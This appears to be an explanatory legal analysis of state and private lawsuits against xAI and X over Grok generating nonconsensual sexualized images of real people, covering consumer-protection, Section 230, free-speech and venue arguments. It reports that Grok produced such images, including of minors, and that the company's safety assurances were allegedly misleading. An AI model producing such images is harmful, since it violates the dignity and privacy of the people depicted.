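British MP Jess Asato is suing over sexualized images that Grok users made of her. The company has denied her claims, arguing that obviously fictitious AI-generated content can't breach a person's right to privacy, Claims Journal reports. That argument would not help much in Virginia or Oregon, where the states don't have to prove a breach of privacy. It is also in some tension with the November statement, although a company can consistently call an image abhorrent and deny legal responsibility for it.

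The companies have also challenged state laws directly. In April, xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law's "onerous, nationwide requirements" violated the company's constitutional rights (Woodruff, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*).

A second challenge, to a Minnesota law, is much closer to the Grok dispute. Since 1 August, the state has banned apps and websites that let users generate nonconsensual sexualized imagery, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Musk's company sued to stop the law, and Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reported that a judge asked why it had waited three months to sue. Techdirt has little sympathy for Musk or nudification apps but argued that the law was not narrowly tailored.

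On 4 September, US District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block a Minnesota law that regulates what an AI tool can make, even though the Justice Department had supported Musk's company, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). Such a refusal usually isn't a final decision on whether a law is constitutional. It is still a bad sign for the company, because Virginia and Oregon mostly object to what the companies said about their tools, and states have much more freedom to police those statements than to regulate what the tools can make.

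### Narrow wording and general assurances

In Virginia and Oregon, the companies will probably begin with standard consumer protection defenses. They can point out that X's January announcement named "the Grok account" and "Grok in X" but never standalone Grok, which a careful reader could have noticed.

The states can reply that X was addressing millions of ordinary users, most of whom don't keep track of the different versions of Grok. A consumer survey would be good evidence of how readers understood the post. The precise wording would be a weak defense if most readers thought Grok would no longer undress anyone, but Virginia's case about that post would be hard to win if most understood that it covered only replies on X.

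The companies can argue that "zero tolerance" and other broad assurances expressed an attitude and did not state a fact. In *Lambert v. Downtown Garage* (2001), Virginia's Supreme Court treated a car dealer's praise of a used vehicle as opinion. Courts usually ask whether someone could check the claim. In the November statement, for example, "sophisticated" is an opinion about the classifiers, but an engineer could verify whether they screen every prompt.

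"Zero tolerance" falls somewhere between an opinion and a factual claim. It suggests that X acts whenever it finds an abusive image, and the states could disprove that with records of reports that X ignored. X's claim that it removes child abuse material is more specific, so it will be harder to dismiss as opinion.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Tennessee teenagers' case could test how far this protection goes. The companies are likely to raise Section 230 against the states as well. They can argue that the user picked the photograph and typed the request, so the user made the image and Grok was only a tool, like photo-editing software.

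Section 230 may not protect the companies, because it also treats anyone responsible for creating information "in whole or in part" as a provider of it. When a user gives Grok a photograph and a written request, Grok draws the new picture. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it doesn't protect generative AI. Their view doesn't bind courts, which interpret the text Congress passed, but the text seems to support them.

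The states' main claims concern the companies' own statements, so they don't depend on who made the images. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar users from suing a messaging app for allegedly breaking its promise to unmask and ban bullies. X's promise to stop certain edits is similar.

Vaguer assurances are weaker grounds for a claim. The same appeals court ruled for the dating app Grindr in 2025, treating its general statement about providing a safe environment as a description of how it moderated users' content. In September 2026, a California federal judge dismissed claims that Google had falsely advertised its Play Store as safe despite scam apps, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs may amend those claims. SpaceXSI can cite both rulings to defend the "zero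 tolerance" statement. The states will answer that Musk's own company made Grok, whereas outside developers made the scam apps.

Section 230 helps the companies most against Oregon's allegation that abusive images stayed on X for a week or more, because deciding what to remove is a publisher's job. But even against that allegation the defense is doubtful, because X's own chatbot account posted the images.

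State judges have also let similar cases proceed. The Richmond court held that Section 230 did not bar Virginia's case against TikTok. In February, a California judge tentatively reached the same conclusion about California's suit against TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). TikTok mostly shows videos that its users made, so it had a better claim to Section 230 protection than SpaceXSI does.

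### Free speech and federal limits

The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so the companies may argue that X's January post was a contribution to a public controversy instead. Nike made the same argument after critics accused it of lying about conditions in its overseas factories. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) that Nike's replies to its critics were commercial speech, because the company was making factual claims about its own business to protect its sales. X's post looks even more commercial, since it told users which features they would have to pay for.

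Free speech would be a more serious obstacle to an order that changed what Grok can draw. A ban on all sexual images would cover legal pictures of invented adults, which the Constitution generally protects. An order limited to sexualized images of real people made without their consent would be easier to defend, and one limited to explicit images easier still. X challenged an earlier Minnesota law on election deepfakes under both the First Amendment and Section 230, though the judge disagreed with the Section 230 argument, according to FindLaw.

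The companies could also argue that federal policy leaves no room for states to regulate AI. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the department's support in Minnesota suggests it might help here too. But an executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. Virginia and Oregon are also using general consumer laws from the 1970s, which apply to car dealers as well as chatbots. Jones told Reuters that attorneys general had "stepped into the breach" because the federal government had not acted, Claims Journal reports. The Richmond court rejected TikTok's argument that federal law overrode Virginia's claims.

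### Progress of the cases

Neither state's case appears to have had a hearing or ruling by early December. After receiving a lawsuit, defendants generally have 21 days to respond in Virginia and 30 in Oregon, so the first responses may not arrive until mid-December or later.

The companies may first try to change courts. They have fought to move private lawsuits over Grok's images to Texas, with mixed results. In July, a New York federal judge refused to delay the transfer of one case to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). In September, a California judge declined to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

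This tactic should be harder to use against a state. Virginia and Oregon never agreed to Grok's terms of service, so the clause about where users must sue shouldn't bind them. Moving the cases to federal court would also be difficult, because both states are suing under their own laws, and a state doesn't count as a citizen under the rule that lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states.

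Baltimore's similar case may produce a useful ruling first. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) seeks penalties and an injunction, but no decision on it appears to be public. In Virginia's suit against TikTok, the court ruled on whether the case could proceed about nine months after filing. At that pace, the Richmond court would decide the same question about Grok around August 2027.
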